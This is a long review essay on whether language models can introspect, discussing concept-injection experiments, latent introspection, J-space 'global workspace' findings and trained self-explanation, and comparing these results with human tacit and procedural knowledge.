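Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put concepts into the internal activity of several Claude models and asked the models about them. This is how the technique, concept injection, works for the concept "bread":

1. Record the model's activity just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for the same request about other words. The remaining list of numbers represents bread.
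2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the list of numbers to the activity at one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
4. Ask again without adding anything, to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

A reply counted as a success only if it made sense, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The report had to come first because the injection also makes the model more likely to write "bread", and a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

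Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength that Lindsey found, so the figure somewhat overstates its typical performance. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. The model also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it was not claiming to detect injections just to be able to mention the injected concept.

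In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording even though the model did not report it. Training also seems to matter, because models that had only learned to predict text reported injections no more often when a concept had been injected than when none had.

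In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen, Claude was claiming a choice it never made. But in Claude's case the visible text was the same both times, so the false claim must have depended on the earlier internal activity.

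### Detecting a concept without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 14%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple".

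Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, so they guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their behaviour with plausible guesses about its causes. Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct answers to the injection, which continued during the reply and pushed the model towards the word. When they stopped injecting before the reply, Qwen named the right concept much less often.

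The wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts, which is good evidence that the concepts' content was not available to the model on those trials, though it may be on others. The researchers also gave the model a hint by making it say the concept's name before they asked about the injection. This helped Qwen identify concepts more than it helped it detect injections, which they take as evidence of two separate mechanisms. But a hint that contains the name would help more with naming even if there were only one mechanism.

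Some of the detections may not be genuine either. In one setting where Qwen did well, it also said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt like it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than that, so a general tendency to agree can't fully explain its detections. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

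### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They removed the injection before asking about it in the second exchange, so nothing was then pushing the model towards an answer. The text contained no clue either, so the model could succeed only by using values that the network had stored while processing the first exchange.

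The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, seemed to fail. Its probability of saying yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The researchers also used a logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so the model had a strong signal that mostly did not reach its answer.

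The model also retained some information about which concept was injected. When it had to choose from a list of nine concepts, its probabilities at a late layer carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the right one, which is roughly like narrowing nine equally likely options to three. It almost always identified programming but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model recognizing that anyone injected it.

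These results suggest that a link existed but the model did not use it in its report, because changing the prompt alone changed the report. It is less clear what the prompt changed. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text worked better than the explanatory document, giving 84% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injections also shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore be that the model becomes less certain about anything it was already unsure of.

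### Information that never reaches the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight smaller open models, none with more than 15 billion weights. He gave them ordinary test questions, altered part of their internal activity, and asked whether their computation had changed. In matching sham runs, he altered nothing. The score is

*A* = P(altered > sham) + ½ P(altered = sham)

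where each run gets a number for how strongly the model reported a change. A model that can't tell the difference scores 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

However, the network's activity did contain this information in two of the models, where a probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Ferrara also tested a model trained to report such alterations. It correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, and the test used alterations that were not in its training data.

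So the architecture allows a link, whereas no amount of training could have reconnected P.S.'s hemispheres. Before training, the models may have had a link they didn't use, or they may have had no working link but been able to acquire one. The probe can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it shows only that the information is present.

The score of 0.5007 may also miss partial access. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, which guarantees a score of exactly 0.5. But it stated lower confidence in that answer when he had altered its activity, and scoring its confidence instead of its answers gave 0.647. The other studies used larger models and injected recognizable concepts, so their results don't necessarily conflict with Ferrara's.

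### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three types of question about a network:

- What kind of input activates a given feature? For a feature that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, the answer might be "city names".
- What happens to the output if researchers replace some internal activity with activity from another input? The prompt might be about Paris, and the replacement might come from a prompt about Rome.
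- Would the answer change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as a hint?

The researchers obtained the correct answers to the last two by making the change and observing the output. For features, they used existing descriptions that other software had generated. They tested the trained model on 1,550 features it had not seen in training, and another language model judged how well its descriptions matched the existing ones. They also measured how well a description predicted when a direction in the network would be active. Several models tried to explain the same network, Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the first column is the judge's score out of 100, and the second is the correlation between predicted and real activity for new kinds of input, multiplied by 100.

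| Explainer | Match with descriptions | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than a much larger model explained it. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage on the other two types of question, and they call this privileged access. But the advantage isn't unique to the model itself, because Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well. It probably comes from having similar internal representations. Results from the 70-billion-weight model also support this. That model needed an extra step to translate the smaller model's activity into its own format, and its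 score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained that step to line up the two models' activity.

The set-up also differs from introspection because the researchers took activity from a fixed copy of the model and gave it to a trained copy as input, as if it were a word in the prompt. This is more like reading a scan of someone else's brain in a familiar format than noticing one's own thoughts. The method could still be very useful for interpretability if the descriptions are right. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can predict when a feature will be active without describing what the feature does, because the label may describe something that merely tends to occur at the same time.

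### Reporting a disposition

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave models preferences that they could not guess from common sense. One fictional character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other respects. His hidden preferences are five random weights, and he picks the machine with the higher value of

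*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is one attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and each *p* is its weight. The researchers trained models on the choices of 100 such characters without ever stating the weights. They then estimated the weights that a model was using from its choices, and asked it in a separate conversation what the weights were. The correlation between the two measures how faithful the report is.

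The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to make the intended choices long before it could accurately report how it made them. Early in training, its choices matched the intended weights quite well (a correlation of 0.82), but the faithfulness of its reports was only 0.25. With further training on choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become faithful.

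When the researchers removed parts of the training layer by layer, they found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the faithful version. This suggests that the preferences originally formed too late in the network for its reporting mechanisms to use them. Another experiment supports this more directly. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences after ordinary training, but it did much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

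They also looked for a sign of faithfulness that doesn't depend on the report. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one model from the early version of Qwen3-32B and one from the later version. They measured which parts of the new training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap between the two averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. But all the faithful models came from the later version, so the difference could reflect some other effect of that version's longer training. Comparing faithful and unfaithful models that had been trained for the same length of time would help rule this out.

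These preferences are closer to a method than an injected concept is, because they determine how the model chooses. But the question supplied the form of the rule, and the model only had to fill in five numbers. The question was also about the character's preferences, so the model may have learned a fact about Gregor Samsa ("he hates noise") and used it both to choose and to report.

### A space for reportable concepts

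In July 2026, Anthropic published research on why models can report some of their internal activity and not the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that makes a model likely to say a particular word, either now or later. If *h* is the activity at some layer and *z* is the activity at the last layer, they calculated

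*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*

over many positions in a thousand texts. *J* estimates how a small change at that layer usually affects the end of the network. Combining it with the model's final step, which turns activity into scores for words, gives a direction in the network's activity for each word. The "J-space" contains whatever activity a small number of these directions can represent at once, typically about 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity.

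The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, but when they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction at every position in the text, it named rugby. The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers had chosen directions that affect the model's output. To test whether the effect was specific to the J-space, they split a fuller representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 or 7% of its variation, and the part outside. Swapping the inside part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

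The J-space also affects reasoning that the model does not write out. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8 without mentioning spiders. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to 6. The definition of the J-space did not guarantee this result, so it is better evidence that the space does more than store words for output.

Other computation takes place outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to speaking grammatically all day without thinking about grammar.

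An experiment on line breaks comes even closer to showing a skill that works independently of what the model says about it. The model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke the lines. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing.

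This resembles a declarative/procedural divide because the same information can guide performance in one form and support a report in another. But the model could report the line length once it was asked, whereas H.M. could not recall his training however he was asked. Factual knowledge also doesn't belong entirely to one side. When the researchers removed the most active J-space content, the model still did well on multiple-choice questions about facts, but it did worse on trivia questions that it had to answer freely, and its multi-step reasoning collapsed. The division is closer to the one between deliberate and automatic thinking, which is how the researchers describe it.

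Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* draws on a theory of conscious access in the brain, in which a small "workspace" makes selected information available to many processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the version that inspired the research, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement may have improved the experiments, but it also means that their commentary isn't entirely independent.

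In the J-space experiments, researchers injected concepts only while the model was reading the question, and started its reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model then named the right concept in most trials. Injected content can evidently reach this model's report even when the injection stops before the reply. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the result doesn't show whether the model can detect an injection.

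### Does any of this reach a method?

None of these experiments shows that a model can report an algorithm because it used that algorithm. The closest evidence on arithmetic comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written working. In the J-space, 21 appeared first, then 42, then the answer, 49. The model can usually report intermediate results held in this form, so it might well be able to report the order of its steps accurately.

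That account would still not explain how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. For 36 + 59, the J-space method could easily miss both the estimate of the total and the calculation of the last digit, because it finds only concepts that a single token can name. Swapping number words in the J-space also worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that doesn't match the words.

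It is therefore unclear whether Claude's account of carrying the 1 was wrong because no link existed between the calculation and the report, or because the model had such a link and did not use it. The answer might differ between parts of the calculation, since the features for the last digit could be available to a report while the estimate is not.

Researchers could test this by building on the multiplication model that Bai and colleagues studied, which worked in columns even though its training text multiplied in rows. They could train a larger model in the same way, one that can also answer questions, and check that it too works in columns. If it described its method as working in rows, it would probably be repeating its training text. If it described working in columns, it might have access to its method, or the description might have come from another textbook. To distinguish these,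 the researchers would need to compare it with a copy that works in rows. The training of both copies should cover the two descriptions equally, without indicating which one applies to the copy being trained. If each copy described its own method, and its description changed when the researchers switched the method inside it, that would be the first good evidence that a model can report how it calculates.

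## Where does the comparison between people and language models break down?

Even if a model could report how it multiplies, it might have acquired the skill and the words for it quite differently from a person who can do the same. The human cases also differ from one another, so the table compares each with the two failures in models, listed in the last two rows.

| Case | What is missing | Where the account comes from | Evidence of separate systems? | What would test the likeness |
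|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia: H.M. traces a star in a mirror | Memory of the practice sessions | Researchers mostly asked about the sessions, not the method | Yes, for learning to read mirrored words and recognizing those words | Find one change to a model that removes a rule it can state but spares the skill, and another that does the reverse |
| Expertise: chick sexers and surgeons | Some or all of the rule | Training, textbooks and what the expert notices | No | Check whether the steps a model states predict its answers to new cases |
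| Practised skill: golfers describe a putt | Memory of the steps in one attempt | General knowledge of the skill | No | Ask a model for its method at each stage while training it to drop its written steps |
| Arithmetic reports: children and adults explain a sum | Sometimes nothing, sometimes memory of a fast step | Memory of the attempt, or the person's usual method | No | Switch a model's method without changing the text, and see whether its report changes |
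| Overshadowing: witnesses describe a robber | Nothing at first, but accuracy or willingness to choose falls afterwards | What the witness saw and has words for | No | Vary how easy the material is to describe, with reasoning of equal length |
| Split brain: P.S. explains the shovel | The pathway that would carry the reason to speech | What the speaking hemisphere saw, plus general knowledge | Two hemispheres, but no separate system for explaining | Show that information about the method exists but can't reach the report, then supply it |
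| Misreported method: Claude adds 36 and 59 | A true account, and possibly a link to the calculation | Training text, the conversation and perhaps traces of the calculation | No | Compare its account with one from a model that never did the sum |
| Failed execution: Claude Sonnet 4 compares 9.11 and 9.9 | Reliable use of a procedure it can describe | Training text and the conversation | No | Stop the model where it goes wrong and ask what that step requires |

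None of the six human cases closely matches a model's failure to execute. In five of them, people can do the task but misremember it or can't describe it accurately. Witnesses who describe a robber do get worse at identifying him, but the description comes first and may cause the problem. Apraxia is closer, since some patients can describe brushing their teeth but can't mime it. But these patients have lost part of a skill they once had, while a model may never have had it.

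### One set of weights

People learn facts and habits with different parts of the brain. *Position* (Park, 2026), a conference paper on memory in AI, summarizes how these parts work. The hippocampus can store an event after one exposure by strengthening connections among a small set of neurons, which keeps memories of similar events separate. The basal ganglia learn from the results of actions. Dopamine signals whether a result was better or worse than expected, but a single result usually changes the connections very little, so a habit takes many repetitions.

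Unlike people, language models learn facts and skills through the same process. The same algorithm adjusts the same weights whether the next token belongs to a date or a worked sum. Facts and skills may still end up in different circuits, since training can produce divisions that nobody designed. Claude's J-space is one such division, but it seems to separate deliberate from automatic processing, not facts from skills.

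Park argues that model learning resembles only the human memory for habits and skills, because models learn gradually, by correcting errors, and what they learn is spread over many weights. On this view, a model that writes out 17 × 6 = 102 step by step is like someone operating an abacus by learned rules without understanding numbers. If that is right, the human distinction between declarative and procedural memory can't explain why models fail to carry out procedures they can describe, because the description and the execution would both be habits. Gradual learning is weak evidence for Park's view, though, since the brain may learn general facts gradually too.

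### A method the model may never have used

An adult who says she carried the 1 may be wrong about how she just did the sum, but she probably did carry the 1 when she was seven. Proceduralization could explain why her account no longer matches her method. Nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku ever added in columns without writing them out. Its training rewarded correct digits, and its two paths, one for the size of the sum and one for the last digit, could have developed without replacing an earlier method, in which case the model had no earlier steps to lose access to.

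This difference isn't absolute. Chick sexers learned from live birds, and most cyclists never followed written instructions for keeping their balance. The small multiplication models, meanwhile, wrote out every step before they learned to leave the steps out. Models like these are the best place to look for something like proceduralization. Developers can also save copies of a model during training, so researchers could check whether an early copy of a model like Claude carried digits internally and a later one stopped. To get the same evidence about an adult, a psychologist would have had to start studying that person in childhood.

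### What an account can draw on

A child who added 5 and 3 by counting up from 5 to 8 can remember doing so, but a language model has no memory of being trained, even though it can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training text. If someone asks how it learned to add, its answer comes from its weights and the text in front of it, including whatever they contain about how models learn.

A model knows many facts without remembering how it learned them. In this respect it resembles people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They have poor memory for events, yet Park cites research in which such patients had normal language and general knowledge. However, remembering training is different from remembering a calculation. H.M. could have described what he was doing while he did it, and a model's later forward passes can use values from earlier ones. So the lack of any memory of training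 doesn't explain why Claude misreported a sum it had just done.

Models also have far more accounts to imitate than a child does. A seven-year-old who has never learned to add in columns is unlikely to claim that she added that way, and one who can explain carrying fluently has at least learned the method. A model has read many explanations of how people add, so it can give the same account without ever having used the method.

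Ericsson and Simon suggested that specific details make a report more convincing. This is one of the better tests of human reports, but it is less reliable for language models. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it gave specific numbers for every step, but anyone who knows the school method can work out those numbers without having seen how Claude got its answer.

### Fast and slow learning

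A more popular comparison likens a model's context to fast learning in the brain and its weights to slow learning. It comes from complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995. A brain that generalizes needs overlapping patterns, so that what it learns about robins also applies to sparrows. But if it changed those patterns drastically after meeting one penguin, it might forget that other birds fly. As *Complementary Structure-Learning Neural Networks for Relational Reasoning* (2021) explains, the theory's solution is two systems. The hippocampus can learn quickly because it keeps its patterns separate, while the neocortex, most of the brain's outer layer, has to learn slowly because its patterns overlap. In most models of the theory, according to *Episodic looking* (2026), the hippocampus stores and replays episodes, and the slower system gradually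 learns their general structure.

*Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (2024) compares the context to the hippocampus and the network to the neocortex, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes a similar comparison. The likeness is real, because training changes the weights slowly, over a huge number of examples, whereas a model can use a new rule as soon as it appears in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

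The brain replays its memories on its own, but *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) finds no clear equivalent in language models. What a user types affects the weights only if developers later train on it. The context also keeps the exact words, while the hippocampus rebuilds a memory from a cue, as when the word "summer" brings back a beach and the sound of waves.

*A Theory of Appropriateness* likens learning from the context both to the hippocampus and to working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number while someone dials it. H.M.'s case is a reason to distinguish the two, because he lost the use of his hippocampus but kept his working memory. A model's context serves both functions, so a model that loses its context loses both.

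The theory's outline also simplifies human learning. The 2018 review *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* cites evidence that the hippocampus also helps people generalize, and that the neocortex can learn faster than the theory first assumed when new information fits existing knowledge.

The main problem with applying the comparison to the gap between explaining and executing is that fast and slow learning don't correspond to declarative and procedural knowledge. The fast-learning hippocampus stores events and the slow-learning neocortex stores general facts, both of which are declarative, while skills such as mirror reading depend heavily on the basal ganglia. A model's weights contain both facts and skills. Park likens the weights to the basal ganglia, while complementary learning systems theory suggests the neocortex. Both comparisons may help us think about how models learn,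 but neither explains why a model can describe a procedure and then carry it out incorrectly.

### Can a model have tacit knowledge?

Some philosophers think the human concepts are still worth keeping. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies was looking for something between two extremes. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it retrieves the rule from a store and applies it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, however it produces them. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform to a rule about ears and also to one about pupils. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, it needs an internal structure that makes it behave as the rule describes. Davies set three conditions:

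- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs mean something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
- **Causal systematicity.** A common mechanism handles all the inputs that fit the same pattern, such as every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorized each question separately would fail.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs share some property that sets the mechanism going.

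Davies thought that neural networks failed the last condition, because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar inputs only need similar representations, not identical ones. She may be conceding more than she has to, because the first layer of most language models gives a token the same list of numbers wherever it appears, and later layers adjust the list to fit the context. Two sentences that both contain "coffee" therefore usually share a property at the first layer, although two paraphrases with no words in common may not.

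Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model, in 2022. They first disrupted the model's activity so that it got a fact wrong, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought back the right answer. Next they changed some weights in the middle layers to alter a fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as expected if one mechanism handled all the questions about a fact.

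The edits didn't always generalize and sometimes changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well, so the method may not reliably locate the mechanism. For these reasons, Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

Davies's definition of tacit knowledge helps describe how Claude added 36 and 59. Claude's feature for 6 plus 9 was active in this sum and also helped predict the year of a journal volume, so it looks like the common mechanism Davies required. Claude's correct answers also conform to the rule about carrying the 1, but the researchers found no mechanism for carrying. By Davies's standard, Claude probably has tacit knowledge of a method it only partly described, and merely conforms to the rule it stated.

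However, the definition doesn't require the knowledge to be hard to put into words. GPT-J can state a fact that Budding counts as tacit by completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The fact counts as tacit because an outside observer can't simply read it off the weights. Polanyi's cyclist, by contrast, has tacit knowledge because the cyclist can't state it. Budding's argument therefore supports the claim that models have internal structures worth calling knowledge, but not the claim that they know more than they can tell.

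### Separate notes for facts and procedures

Designers of AI agents, models that act over many steps with the help of software, have a more practical reason to keep the distinction. Leung and colleagues note that an agent may know what a diamond pickaxe is and still plan badly in the game Minecraft, for instance by trying to smelt a diamond instead of mining it. They propose storing procedures as a graph of goals, in which a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to the simplest actions. Software finds the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the model's prompt. In the strictest version of the method, the software also rejects any action whose requirements the agent hasn't met.

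The graph described as procedural memory is, in human terms, declarative knowledge about a procedure, like a recipe, because anyone can inspect and correct it. Rejecting invalid actions may well improve execution, but the help comes from outside the model, much as a checklist helps a pilot who might forget a step.

*TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents learn two lists of rules from experience. One contains facts about the environment, such as that nobody can see inside a closed container. The other contains tips for action, such as to keep looking after finding the first of several objects. When two discarded rules contradict each other, the system looks for a hidden condition that would make each right in some situations. Combined with an existing method for improving an agent's skills, the two lists raised the overall score on one benchmark by 15.4 percentage points.

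Pei and colleagues took the idea from Anderson's distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge, but they don't claim that the model itself contains such a division. Their results couldn't show one, because both lists are sentences that the model reads, and keeping them separate can help whether or not the model has two kinds of memory. They also sort the rules partly by whether breaking a rule makes the task fail or just makes the agent less efficient, which is a different distinction from Anderson's.

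### Knowledge that nobody has written down

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that models lack an important kind of tacit knowledge altogether. Harry Collins, a sociologist, spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. He once sent some of them a professional-looking paper that attacked their standard method and asked whether they would follow it up. They declined, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because of the paper's style. Collins and Thorne think that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups of experts, which models can't join.

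Some unwritten knowledge eventually reaches print. Scientists who built an early type of laser from circuit diagrams often put a heavy component on the bench, which made one of its wires too long, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component above the laser, even if they didn't know why it mattered. Physicists only later described the difference in terms of the wire's electrical properties. Collins and Thorne argue that language models often seem to get cleverer because people have written down more of what they know, while new unwritten knowledge keeps appearing.

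Collins and Thorne gave language models and people a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant who wants to win a car chooses one of three boxes. One holds the car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models tested in April 2025 advised switching. Collins and Thorne kept ten of the 14 replies from people, and all ten raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat.

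The contrast is striking, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers explained the original problem and its solution to the people just before asking the new question, which must have made the apocalypse stand out. The models received only the new question. Two of the four replies the researchers discarded gave an answer without a reason, so those people may also have missed the point. Advising a switch isn't clearly wrong either, since the question doesn't specify that the contestant wants a goat.

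Their explanation also seems hard to disprove. Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon solve the puzzle because people will have discussed it in writing or developers will have added the answer by hand. A better test would be to keep new puzzles private and try them on successive models. If later models did better, published discussion of those puzzles couldn't be the reason. Collins and Thorne report that a 2023 version of ChatGPT failed when the boxes had glass doors and a later version succeeded, perhaps because people had discussed that puzzle online. But ChatGPT also handled a version that Collins had invented, in which the goats left droppings on their way into the boxes, and the researchers admit that they don't know how.

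Collins and Thorne go too far in claiming that models fail as soon as a question is new. Chuma and colleagues describe a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics, which people found with an AI model and announced in July 2026. Collins and Thorne could answer that mathematics has unusually fixed rules, and they accept that computers can contribute to such fields. Their argument is more convincing about judgements that depend on a community, such as which papers deserve attention.

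*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this narrower view. It measured how well stated rules convey 1,270 concepts to language models. The rules already worked for 321 concepts, and the paper projects that they will work for another 884 as models improve. Larger models and better messages didn't seem to help with the remaining 65, which the paper connects with Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a community. The results suggest that the models might lack this knowledge, rather than have it and be unable to express it. If so, these concepts don't show a gap between knowing and telling. Because the 884 is a forecast, the number of concepts that resist explanation could be larger or smaller.

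Unwritten knowledge can't explain why Claude misreported how it added 36 and 59, because people have written about addition at length. Collins and Thorne's idea of "overshadowing", in which a familiar text leads a model to overlook the details of a question, fits better. This is unrelated to the overshadowing studied in witnesses who describe a face. For example, when GPT-4o was told that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive substance and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later, it answered 50%, as if this were the usual story of Schrödinger's cat. The school method may dominate explanations of addition in the same way. If it does, models should misreport their method more uniformly on tasks that have one standard textbook explanation than on tasks that people explain in many ways.

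### Which tests and inferences carry over?

Several tests designed for people work on models with little change. Researchers can choose problems on which two methods give different answers, as psychologists did with letter strings that broke a grammar's rules of order but kept its letter pairs. They can also adapt Nisbett and Wilson's test with observers by giving a second model only the arithmetic problem and the first model's answer, then asking how the first model probably got it. If the two models' explanations match, including their mistakes, the first model's explanation is no evidence that it has access to its own method.

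Response times are less useful for studying language models than for studying people. A child takes longer to count on five than to count on two, but a forward pass uses about the same amount of computation for 2 + 1 as for 36 + 59. The time a model takes to produce one token therefore reveals almost nothing about its method. Researchers can study the model's errors instead. They can also alter its internal activity, which psychologists can rarely do precisely in people.

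Researchers can repeat a test more easily with a model than with a child, because they can restart the model from the same state each time, whereas the child begins to remember the answers. But a thousand runs of one model are like a thousand trials with one person, so a consistent result may not apply to other models.

Double dissociations are also easier to look for in models than in people, because researchers can disable chosen parts of a model and restore them afterwards. But this doesn't strengthen the conclusions they can draw from scores alone. To match the anatomical evidence from people, researchers would have to identify the circuits for stating a rule and for applying it, and show that each still works when they disable the other.

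Everyday inferences from what people say need the most care when applied to language models. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who clearly explains how to compare decimals will compare 9.9 and 9.11 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 explained the method correctly and still got the comparison wrong. Inferences from a failure to explain could also be misleading. When a skilled adult can't explain a method, we can reasonably ask whether she once knew the steps and has forgotten them, and perhaps look for an old teacher or textbook. With a model, there may be no earlier version of the method to find.
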